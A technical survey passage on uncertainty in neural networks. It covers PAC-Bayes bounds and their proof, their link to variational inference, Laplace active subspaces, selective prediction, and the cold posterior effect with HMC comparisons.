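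The true uncertainty in real datasets is unknown. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated new outcomes from known random functions with known noise. They could then compute which functions remained plausible given the training data. When epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of these functions, its true rank correlation with aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.42. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimated uncertainties was within 0.15 of the true value, and for ordinary deep ensembles it was slightly below the true value. Wizgall and colleagues, among them Mucsányi, therefore consider the entanglement less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. All their tasks involved predicting quantities, so the question remains open for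 classifiers.

More seriously, they also found that the epistemic estimates of all the methods tracked the spread of plausible functions better than they tracked the expected error of the prediction. If every network drawn from Q makes the same mistake, the networks agree with one another, and no measure of disagreement will detect the mistake.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information, despite acknowledging its drawbacks, because it has helped to find misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that, in the most comprehensive benchmark for outlining objects in images, the measure that theory recommends for a task often did not perform best. It is therefore safer to choose a measure by testing it on the task at hand.

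### Varying a million weights in a few directions

When a network predicts a quantity rather than a label, weight uncertainty can provide an interval for its prediction. One draws many settings of the weights, runs the network with each, and takes the range that contains the middle 90% of the outputs. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, October 2026) proposes a way to do this for a network that has already been trained.

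Their method is a Laplace approximation that varies the weights in only a few directions, each of which is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once. It looks for the directions in which the loss bends most sharply. For a million weights, the full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries, but an iterative algorithm finds the main directions without ever building it. The variance along direction j is

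σ_j² = 1 / (β λ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the curvature of the average loss, σ₀ is the width of the prior, and β sets how much the data count. The method takes random steps from the trained weights along these directions and runs the full network each time.

Under Bayes' rule, β is the number of training cases divided by the variance of the noise. Edeling and Coveney leave out the number of cases, which gives the whole training set the influence of one average case. With 1,000 cases and the same prior, this makes the distribution up to 32 times as wide. They then add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out measurements.

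They first tried a network of 2,701 weights that learns a noisy wave. Their scaling needed two directions, while the standard Bayesian one needed 31 with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000. By that point, the average prediction had become visibly worse. They then tried a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Their scaling needed only three directions, while the standard one gave intervals that covered only about 60% of the measurements even with 50 directions.

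These results are weaker evidence against Bayes' rule than they seem. The intervals come only from varying the weights, yet they have to cover noisy measurements. The noise in the wave problem has a standard deviation of 0.1, so even if the network had learned the curve perfectly, an interval would need to extend about 0.16 either side of it to cover 90% of the measurements. The usual remedy is to add the noise separately. Edeling and Coveney's wider distribution makes up for the missing noise, and so mixes aleatoric uncertainty into what looks like epistemic uncertainty. This would explain why their results hardly changed between 50 and 1,000 training points, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. They also measured coverage on the same data they used to choose the number of directions (only 103 mixtures for concrete), so the good coverage there is partly a result of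 that choice.

Edeling and Coveney's third network, with about 1.6 million weights, generates molecules as strings of characters. Ordinarily, 87% of its strings were chemically valid. This fell to 69% with the new scaling for one direction and 44% for three, while the standard scaling made almost no difference. They call this a sensitivity study, and they did not expect better probabilities from a model that was already reasonably calibrated. They have not shown that the method helps identify a classifier's mistakes. Highfield, a co-author of Coveney's, points out in *How Science Works* (2026) that the method has not been shown to detect a chatbot's hallucinations either.

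### Selective prediction

A clinic can use uncertainty without splitting it. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers.

Suppose a clinic's classifier makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases, an error rate of 10%. The clinic refers the 20% of cases with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor. If those 2,000 cases contain 600 of the errors, the remaining 8,000 contain 400, so their error rate is 5%. Referring 2,000 cases at random would remove about 200 errors and leave the rate at about 10%. A perfect ranking would put all the errors first, so referring 1,000 cases would remove every error.

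A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered cases against coverage, for every threshold. If the most uncertain half of the cases contains 850 errors, for example, the error rate at 50% coverage is 3%. The clinic can decide whether lowering the error rate from 5% to 3% is worth another 3,000 referrals.

The 5% error rate covers only the cases the classifier did not refer to doctors. If doctors misread 10% of the 2,000 referred cases, they add 200 errors to the classifier's 400, and the clinic's overall error rate is 6%. The classifier would have classified 1,400 of those referred cases correctly. Its 400 errors are hard to catch because their uncertainty was too low to trigger a review. These figures apply only while new cases come from the same source as those used to draw the curve.

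The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a good curve. Mutual information can order cases poorly because it is zero for a photograph to which every network gives a probability of 0.5, even though the predicted label may well be wrong. Predictive entropy ranks this photograph as most uncertain. With two labels, predictive entropy gives the same ranking as the averaged confidence, so weight uncertainty can improve the ranking only by changing the average.

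On ImageNet the improvement was small. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how often each method assigned higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct prediction. Most methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, came within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary network. Two evidential methods, which train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities, did considerably better, but they were less accurate and lost their advantage on a score that combines accuracy with the quality of the ranking. The confidence of one ordinary network was almost as useful as the alternatives that required more computation for deciding which of these photographs to refer.

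## The PAC-Bayes theorem and its link to variational inference

Variational inference does not limit how often the resulting network will misread new photographs. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, notes that Bayesian methods offer no theoretical guarantee for unseen data. The PAC-Bayes guarantee on the overall error rate applies to any distribution Q over weights, whatever method produced it, and depends on the same KL(Q||P) term as the ELBO.

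### Why a low training error proves little

Suppose we fix a network's weights before seeing any data and then test it on n labelled cases. Each case is like the toss of a biased coin, so the share of errors will rarely be far from the true error rate. This argument fails if we train the network on the same cases, because training picks the weights for their success on those cases, and some of that success is luck.

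With a list of M candidate networks, drawn up in advance, one can allow for the luck directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( log(M/δ) / (2n) )

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 cases, where the best classifier is wrong on 26% of the cases. With δ = 0.05, its true error rate is at most 32.2%. Alquier then considers a small neural network for images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 100 hidden units and weights that can only be −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.9 on the error rate. Researchers call this bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not match the formula but is also vacuous.)

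PAC-Bayes bounds replace the term log M, which treats every candidate alike, with KL(Q||P). If P spreads its probability evenly over the M candidates and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, KL(Q||P) is still log M. If Q spreads its probability evenly over half of them, KL(Q||P) is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large M is. A network that works well over a wide range of weights can therefore have a much better bound than one that works only at precise values.

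### What the theorem guarantees

For two error rates p and q, kl(p||q) in lower case is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities:

kl(p||q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The 0.37 nats between the 90% coin and the fair one, for example, is kl(0.9||0.5). The theorem concerns a randomised predictor, also called the Gibbs classifier, which draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. Its training error is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and its true error is the average of their true error rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all Q at once:

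kl(training error of Q || true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n

Only the n examples are random. They must be drawn independently from one source, which is fixed beforehand along with P, n and δ. An unrepresentative sample, with too many easy cases for instance, can make the inequality false, but the probability of this is at most δ. If 1,000 clinics each collected their own training set and computed a bound with δ = 0.025, on average at most 25 of the bounds would be false, but no clinic could tell from its bound whether it was one of them.

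Q can depend on the examples in any way. An engineer may train a thousand versions of a network against the same P, keep the one with the lowest bound, and report that bound with the original δ, because the inequality holds for all thousand versions at once.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, call P a reference distribution, and it need not represent anyone's beliefs. They also warn against confusing the PAC-Bayes "posterior" Q with a Bayesian posterior, since no likelihood has to connect Q to P. A poorly chosen P still gives a valid bound, though probably a useless one, because training will have to move Q far from it. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, identifies the best P as the average of the Qs that training would produce over all possible training sets. Any other P makes the average KL(Q||P) larger.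 With the best P, the average KL measures only how much Q varies from one training set to the next, but computing this P requires knowing the distribution that generates the data.

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson analysed a Bayesian estimator with PAC methods in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the version with the binary kl in 2001. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) reduced the dependence on n to the log(2√n/δ) term above. Catoni developed a family of bounds that are linear in the KL term.

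### The proof, step by step

Write r̂(w) for the training error of the network with weights w and r(w) for its true error rate. Maurer's proof begins with a single network, fixed before the data arrive. Averaged over all possible training sets of at least eight examples,

average of e^( n × kl(r̂(w)||r(w)) ) ≤ 2√n

Researchers call this a moment bound. The √n comes from a sum over k, the number of errors the network makes. The probability of exactly k errors depends on the network's true error rate r, but multiplying it by e^(n × kl(k/n||r)) cancels r and gives the probability of k errors for a network whose true error rate is exactly k/n. For most values of k this is of the order of 1/√n, and there are n + 1 values, so the sum is of the order of √n. With 60,000 examples the sum is a little over 300, and 2√n is about 490.

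The moment bound holds for every w, so it also holds on average over networks drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the data, averaging over networks first and training sets second gives the same result as the reverse. Define

A = average over w from P of e^( n × kl(r̂(w)||r(w)) )

A depends only on the training set, and its average over training sets is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average is at most δ, just as no more than a tenth of a population can earn over ten times the average income. So with probability at least 1 − δ, A is at most 2√n/δ.

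Q has not appeared yet. To bring it in, the proof needs a "change of measure", an inequality that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in general form. For any function h of the weights and any Q,

average over w from Q of h(w) ≤ KL(Q||P) + log( average over w from P of e^h(w) )

The inequality holds because its right-hand side minus its left equals the KL divergence from Q to the distribution proportional to P(w) × e^h(w), and a KL divergence is never negative. If h is the log likelihood, the inequality becomes ELBO ≤ log evidence.

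For the theorem, h(w) is n × kl(r̂(w)||r(w)), so the last term is log A, and

average over w from Q of n × kl(r̂(w)||r(w)) ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)

This holds for every Q simultaneously because it can fail only if A is too large, and A does not depend on Q.

The left-hand side is still an average of kl values, whereas the theorem has the kl between two averages. The binary kl is convex, so the kl between the averages is never larger than the average kl. For example, if two networks have training errors of 0 and 20% and true error rates of 10% and 30%, their kl values are 0.105 and 0.026, which average 0.066, while the kl between the averages, kl(0.1||0.2), is 0.037. Replacing the average kl with the kl between the averages and dividing by n completes the proof.

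Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. The same proof method can't improve the √n, because for the 0-1 loss the average in the moment bound is also at least √n. The older version of the bound had log(2n/δ) and divided by n − 1. With 10,000 examples, Maurer's version lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000.

### From the inequality to an error rate

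Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a digit classifier to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. In one of their results, there were n = 60,000 examples, δ was 0.025, the training error of Q was 9.51%, and KL(Q||P)/n was 0.1383. KL(Q||P) was therefore about 8,300 nats, so the 9.9 nats from log(2√n/δ) add little. The right-hand side of the theorem, which I'll call K, is 0.1385.

The true error rate q has to satisfy kl(0.0951||q) ≤ 0.1385. The kl is zero at q = 0.0951 and grows as q rises. It is 0.123 at q = 0.30 and 0.154 at q = 0.33, and repeatedly halving the interval between them gives a limit of 0.315. Researchers call this search "inverting the kl". The randomised predictor's error rate is therefore at most 31.5%, with 97.5% confidence. Reducing δ to one in a million would raise the limit by less than 0.02 percentage points. The 8,300 nats account for nearly all of the gap between 9.5% and 31.5%.

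Computing the exact training error of Q would require averaging over every possible network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead estimate it from 150,000 networks drawn from Q, and invert the kl a second time to account for sampling error. With a failure probability of 1% for this step, a measured error of 9.3% would give an upper bound of about 9.5% on the training error of Q. The two failure probabilities add up to 3.5%, so the overall confidence is 96.5%.

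Inverting the kl takes a computer no time, but it does not give a formula, and for training it is convenient to have one. The usual approach is to replace the kl with something simpler and smaller. For some rate x between p and q,

kl(p||q) = (q − p)² / ( 2x(1 − x) )

Here x(1 − x) is the variance of a coin toss that lands heads with probability x, which is never more than ¼. Replacing it with ¼ gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ 2(q − p)², and from it the square-root form of the bound. The variance is also never more than q, and using q instead gives the quadratic form of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Using ¼ is accurate for error rates near one half but much too large near zero, where the variance is small and q is accurate. The two replacements are equally good when q is ¼.

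*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares these formulas with others, including its own refinement of a bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin. The table shows four methods applied to the digit classifier and to an invented case with a lower error rate, where p is the training error of Q.

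| Method | Upper limit on the true error | p = 0.0951, K = 0.1385 | p = 0.01, K = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl inversion | largest q with kl(p‖q) ≤ K | 0.315 | 0.031 |
| Square-root (Pinsker) | p + √(K/2) | 0.358 | 0.081 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | p + K + √(2pK) | 0.396 | 0.034 |
| Quadratic | (√(p + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.447 | 0.037 |

The square-root form is the best of the three formulas for the digit classifier, where the limit is above 25%, but by far the worst in the low-error case. García-Pérez and colleagues find that it is the tightest formula over the largest range of p and K, while their own formulas are tightest when both are small or when the training error is large. No formula is tighter than inverting the kl, so it makes sense to invert the kl for the final figure and use a formula only during training, if at all. García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to differentiate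 the inverted kl directly, so even training doesn't require a formula.

### A linear bound and its best Q

The same proof with a different h leads to a bound that resembles the ELBO. Let h(w) be λ × (r(w) − r̂(w)), where λ is a positive number chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, provides the moment bound e^(λ²/(8n)). The other steps go through as before, and the convexity step is unnecessary. The result, which Alquier attributes essentially to Catoni, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

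true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + ( KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8n)

It holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If the loss ranges from 0 to C, the last term is λC²/(8n).

A small λ increases the KL term, and a large λ increases the last term. For the digit classifier the best value is about 63,000, which gives 0.358, the same as the square-root form. The two agree because minimising the linear bound over λ produces the square-root form, apart from a small difference in the logarithm. But the best λ depends on KL(Q||P), which is unknown until training ends. Alquier solves this by listing some values of λ in advance and replacing log(1/δ) with log(number of values/δ). A thousand values add 6.9 nats, which is negligible compared with 8,300.

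For a fixed λ, only the training error and the KL term depend on Q. The change of measure, now with h equal to −λ times the training loss, shows which Q minimises their sum:

Q(w) ∝ P(w) × e^( −λ × training loss of w )

This is the Gibbs posterior. Suppose P gives two networks equal probability, and their training errors are 10% and 12%. With λ = 10, the Gibbs posterior splits 55% to 45% between them. With λ = 100 it is 88% to 12%, and with λ = 1,000 the better network has practically all the probability. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs distribution describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Catoni treats the training loss as the energy and λ as the inverse of the temperature, so a large λ corresponds to a "cold" posterior. (Research on cold posteriors has also looked at how λ affects the quality of predictions.)

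The Gibbs posterior solves a minimisation problem, and it is also a sensible way to learn. Alquier proves that with M candidates, n training examples, a uniform P and a suitable λ, the Gibbs posterior's true error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log M/(2n)), on average over training sets. For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, that is 4.8 percentage points. This result does not certify the Gibbs posterior's error rate, because the best candidate's true error rate is unknown.

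### When the two problems coincide

The link to variational inference appears when the loss is the NLL instead of the 0-1 loss. The training loss of w is then its average NLL on the n training cases, so n times the training loss is the total NLL. Setting λ = n turns the Gibbs posterior into

Q(w) ∝ P(w) × e^(−total NLL of w) = P(w) × likelihood(w)

which is Bayes' rule. The minimiser of the PAC-Bayes bound is the exact posterior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, worked out this connection, crediting Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald with earlier versions of the observation.

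It extends to approximations. Multiplying the part of the linear bound that depends on Q by n gives

average over w from Q of total NLL + KL(Q||P) = −ELBO

so lowering the bound and raising the ELBO are the same task for every Q, including when Q has to be a mean-field Gaussian. Bayes by Backprop, with its KL term at full strength, therefore minimises a PAC-Bayes objective. The lowest value this objective can take is minus the log evidence.

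Bayesians often choose between models by comparing their evidence, which favours models that fit well without needing a precise choice of weights. Germain and colleagues point out that the model with the most evidence also has the lowest bound of this kind, which gives a second justification for the practice that does not require believing the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares the log evidence with McAllester's bound instead and finds that, with the NLL as loss and the exact posterior as Q, only the form of the complexity penalty differs. The log evidence includes the KL divergence itself, while McAllester's bound includes a square root in which it is divided by about 2n.

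The ELBO fixes λ at n, while the λ that gives the lowest error bound changes with the KL divergence. For a loss between 0 and 1, that λ is close to n for the digit classifier, whose KL divergence is 8,300 nats, but it would be about 17,000 if the divergence were 600 nats. The bound would then penalise each nat three and a half times as heavily as the ELBO does.

### What does not carry over

The theorems above need a loss with a known maximum, but the NLL is unbounded. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 10^−20 incurs a loss of 46. A common remedy is to set a minimum probability. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use 0.00001, which caps the NLL at 11.5. With λ = n, however, the last term of the linear bound is then 11.5²/8, or 16.6, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore vacuous whatever the data, as it is for any minimum below about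 0.0003.

Germain and colleagues also use a tighter bound of Catoni's, which has no such added term. For the exact posterior it becomes a formula in the evidence and the maximum loss C:

average NLL on new cases ≤ C/(1 − e^(−C)) × ( 1 − (evidence × δ)^(1/n) )

Suppose a two-class model has a log evidence of −300 on 1,000 cases, or 0.30 nats per case, with a probability floor of 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula bounds its average NLL at 1.22. Always answering "50%" scores 0.69, so the bound doesn't show that the model beats guessing, even though the model fits well. More data at the same 0.30 nats per case would lower the bound only to 1.21.

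Another approach is to drop the maximum and assume that very large losses are rare. Germain and colleagues prove such bounds for "sub-Gaussian" and "sub-gamma" losses, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal or a gamma distribution. The bounds include a term with a variance factor that depends on the unknown source of the data. In their linear regression example, this factor involves the true weights and the true noise, so a user would have to assume part of what they wanted to learn from the data. With λ = n, the term also stays the same size as n grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also reports that the choice of λ that reproduces Bayes' rule gives a bound that does not converge. Setting λ to √n makes the term vanish as n grows, but then 60,000 cases influence Q only as much as 245 would under Bayes' rule.

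A bound on the NLL also does not by itself give a useful bound on the error rate, but one can bound the error rate directly. After variational training, one can measure the 0-1 training error of the learned Q and apply the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The resulting bound is valid because the theorem covers every Q, but it may be loose because the ELBO was not designed to make it small.

Bayesian practitioners commonly adjust the width of the prior P to the training data, often by maximising the evidence. The PAC-Bayes theorem does not allow this, because its proof swaps the order of averaging over networks from P and over training sets, which is valid only if P is the same for every training set. In an extreme case, someone could train Q until it memorises the data and then set P equal to Q. KL(Q||P) would be zero, and the formula would give an error bound near zero for a classifier that might be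 no better than chance on new cases.

The engineer can make a milder adjustment, such as tuning the prior's width on the data, by listing the possible widths beforehand. With 1,000 widths, the theorem holds for all of them at once if δ is divided by 1,000, which raises the limit for the digit classifier by about 0.01 percentage points. The centre of the prior has far too many possible values to list, but the engineer can learn it as Seeger did, by fitting P on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest.

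If the strength of the KL term is tuned, as Toure and Stephens did, training no longer targets the exact posterior. A PAC-Bayes bound still holds, provided that P stays fixed and the final calculation uses the full KL divergence, because the tuning only changes which Q training produces.

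## How close practice comes to Bayes' rule, and why sharpened posteriors predict better

Like Toure and Stephens, many researchers change the strength of the KL term. They weaken it because their networks then predict better. If the prior and the likelihood were right and Q matched the exact posterior, the full-strength KL term would give the best predictions on average. So the prior or the likelihood must be wrong, or Q must not match the posterior.

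### What independent weights leave out

The exact posterior of a network usually has many separate peaks, each a group of similar weight settings that fit the training data. Some peaks are copies of one another, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Others give different predictions for new cases. A mean-field Gaussian has only one peak. Variational training tends to fit it to a single peak of the posterior, because a Gaussian wide enough to cover two would put much of its probability in the gap between them, where the fit is poor.

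Even around a single peak, independent weights cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a network learns a curve from two separate clusters of points. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in between. Moving from one of these curves to another requires several weights to change together so that their effects cancel out at the clusters. Independent weights do not vary together, so a Q with high uncertainty in the gap would spoil the fit at the clusters. In 2019 Andrew Foong and colleagues showed that a mean-field network with one hidden layer generally cannot have low uncertainty at two distant clusters and much higher uncertainty between them.

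Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal replied in 2020 that depth helps. Multiplying two matrices with independent entries gives a matrix with correlated entries, as in Toure and Stephens's method. A deep mean-field network can therefore represent much the same distribution over functions as a shallower network with correlated weights. Foong and colleagues agree that suitable distributions exist for deeper networks, but variational training did not find them in their experiments.

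### Too sure of the weights, too unsure of the predictions

These arguments suggest that mean-field networks are overconfident. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be underconfident in ordinary cases.

Consider a linear model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. In the training data the two inputs are always equal, as if someone had recorded the same measurement twice. The data then determine the sum of the weights fairly precisely but reveal nothing about their difference. Suppose that the exact posterior gives a prediction a variance of 0.01 when the inputs are equal. When they are equal in size but opposite in sign, the variance is 1, the same as under the prior. A mean-field Q has to give each weight its own variance d, and the best choice is a harmonic mean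 of the two:

1/d = ½ × (1/0.01) + ½ × (1/1) = 50.5

So d is about 0.02, which is also the variance of the prediction for both kinds of input. This variance is twice the correct value for inputs like the training data and 50 times too small for the unfamiliar ones.

The problem gets worse with more weights. With 1,024 weights and inputs of the same overall size that still vary along a single line, the same formula gives a variance of 0.91, so the mean-field predictions are barely more certain than the prior's. The exact posterior's variance for familiar inputs is still 0.01.

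Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression with the same Gaussian prior on every weight, the mean-field variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact variance. Their evidence for neural networks is only preliminary. They trained two small networks with IVON, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the 512-unit network had much wider intervals where the data lay.

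### Sampling the posterior with 512 processors

For a real network, the best available reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. HMC gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the final position as a sample, using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Each small step requires the gradient over the whole training set, so hardly anyone uses HMC on large networks.

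Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did so with 512 of Google's TPU processors. Their main network was a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, trained on 40,960 images. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. Each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, compared with 500 for the network they trained with SGD.

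No test can prove that such a sampler has found all the important regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared variation between chains with variation within each chain. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, pooling the chains added little variation. But some individual weights differed widely from chain to chain, so the samples probably represent the posterior's predictions better than they represent its weights.

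The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation on the CIFAR-10 test images. "Same label" is the share of images on which a method predicts the same label as HMC, and the last column is the average distance between the method's probabilities and HMC's (0 if identical, 1 if they have nothing in common). The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Distance from HMC |
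|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best minibatch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The minibatch samplers add noise to SGD-like updates and skip the accept-or-reject step. The deep ensemble has no prior to average over, and many researchers consider it non-Bayesian, but it came closer to the Bayesian predictions than the variational method designed to approximate them. This is probably because its 50 networks reach different peaks of the posterior, while the mean-field Q covers one.

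The single SGD network had the worst calibration, and the other methods had similar ECEs. All but the SGD network were somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble and the mean-field network were the best calibrated, and both were more confident than HMC. So coming closer to the exact posterior did not improve calibration here. (On corrupted images HMC did worse than the alternatives, sometimes even worse than the single network.)

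The mean-field result also seems to conflict with the theorem of Odgers and colleagues, under which mean-field predictions should be less confident than exact ones on familiar data. But the theorem is about linear regression, where the posterior has a single peak. A network's posterior has several, and the disagreement between them adds to the exact uncertainty. A mean-field Q leaves this disagreement out. The mean-field training in this study also started from a finished SGD network, which may have kept Q narrow.

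HMC's advantage of six percentage points over SGD is smaller than it looks, because none of these networks used data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. An ordinary 20-layer residual network trained with augmentation, all 50,000 training images and a different normalisation method gets about 92% of the test images right, which is more than HMC, and uses a tiny fraction of the computation.

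### The cold posterior effect

That 92% is the baseline in Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They sampled from posteriors with an adjustable temperature T:

posterior_T(w) ∝ ( P(w) × likelihood(w) )^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold and concentrates on the weight settings that were already most probable. If two settings have equal prior probability and posterior probabilities of 75% and 25%, lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 90% and 10%, and at T = 0.1 the odds are about 59,000 to 1. This T acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the T in temperature scaling.

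Cooling to T = 0.1 has the same effect on the likelihood as counting every training image ten times. Multiplying the KL term in the ELBO by 0.1 also does this, but leaves the prior unchanged. With a Gaussian prior, the two procedures differ only in the width of the prior.

At T = 1, the average of the sampled networks classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the single SGD network. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once T was below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average did better than both the average at T = 1 and the SGD network. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T improved the ECE on both tasks.

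Wenzel and colleagues also found that cold posteriors were already common in the literature. Researchers had used KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and two groups had cooled their posteriors through programming mistakes. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1. They asked why anyone should work on better approximations to the exact posterior if the exact posterior predicts badly.

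### Augmented images and curated labels

The strongest evidence about why sharpened posteriors predict better comes from experiments on data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran the code released by Wenzel and colleagues with and without augmentation, using two normalisation methods, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
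| Augmentation, filter response normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| No augmentation, filter response normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling improved predictions when the network was trained with augmentation and worsened them when it was not, whichever normalisation the network used. This makes sense if a flipped or shifted image provides some new information. The network then learns from more than 50,000 images' worth of data, but the likelihood counts only 50,000, and cooling makes up for some of the difference.

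Augmentation can't be the whole explanation. In a similar test without augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues still found a small effect on accuracy, which was 87.8% at T = 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, with practically the same NLL. The two groups' results for nominally the same network differ by almost three points at T = 1, so the sampler's settings evidently matter too. The film-review experiment also used no augmentation, but when Izmailov and colleagues ran the released code on the reviews with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5% rather than the 81% in the original paper. In their own HMC runs on the reviews, T = 1 had the best accuracy and NLL of the six temperatures they tried.

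In 2022, Seth Nabarro and colleagues tested the explanation another way, by building a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation, and found that cooling still helped.

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes. People who assemble image datasets usually discard images that are hard to label. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three labellers independently agree on its label. If each would choose "cat" with probability 0.8, all three do so with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The correct likelihood is therefore the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/3.

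Aitchison's account also answers an objection to cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues showed that cooled label probabilities no longer add up to 1 unless one includes an extra outcome to take up the rest. They considered this un-Bayesian because the extra outcome can never occur. In Aitchison's account, it occurs whenever labellers disagree about an image, which is then left out of the dataset.

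Curation still seems to explain only part of the effect, and Pitas and Arbel (2022) interpret Aitchison's results this way in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*. CIFAR-10 is also curated, yet cooling to T = 0.1 made the unaugmented networks in the table worse. Pitas and Arbel also cite experiments by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues in which augmentation, curation and a bad prior could each produce a cold posterior effect, so there may be no single cause.

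### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from the usual Gaussian prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 images. A typical network assigned almost every image to the same few classes. Nobody expects photographs to fall into so few classes, so the prior describes people's expectations poorly.

It is less clear that the prior causes the cold posterior effect. Changing the prior's width did not remove the effect in their experiments, although the effect was stronger in deeper and wider networks. In the HMC study, the same kind of prior gave good predictions at T = 1 over a wide range of widths. The prior's shape hardly mattered either. Accuracy on the film reviews was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more large weights.

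In 2022, Vincent Fortuin and colleagues used minibatch samplers and found that priors better suited to the network's design improved predictions and could reduce the advantage of sharpened posteriors. Pitas and Arbel call the results on priors mixed, because the improved priors reduced this advantage in smaller models but increased it in larger ones.

### The approximation

Wenzel and colleagues largely ruled out poor sampling as the cause of the effect. They generated artificial data from networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best, and their minibatch sampler agreed closely with HMC on these data. On real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. These checks are reassuring about small networks, but the HMC comparison used at most three layers of ten units and 100 training examples.

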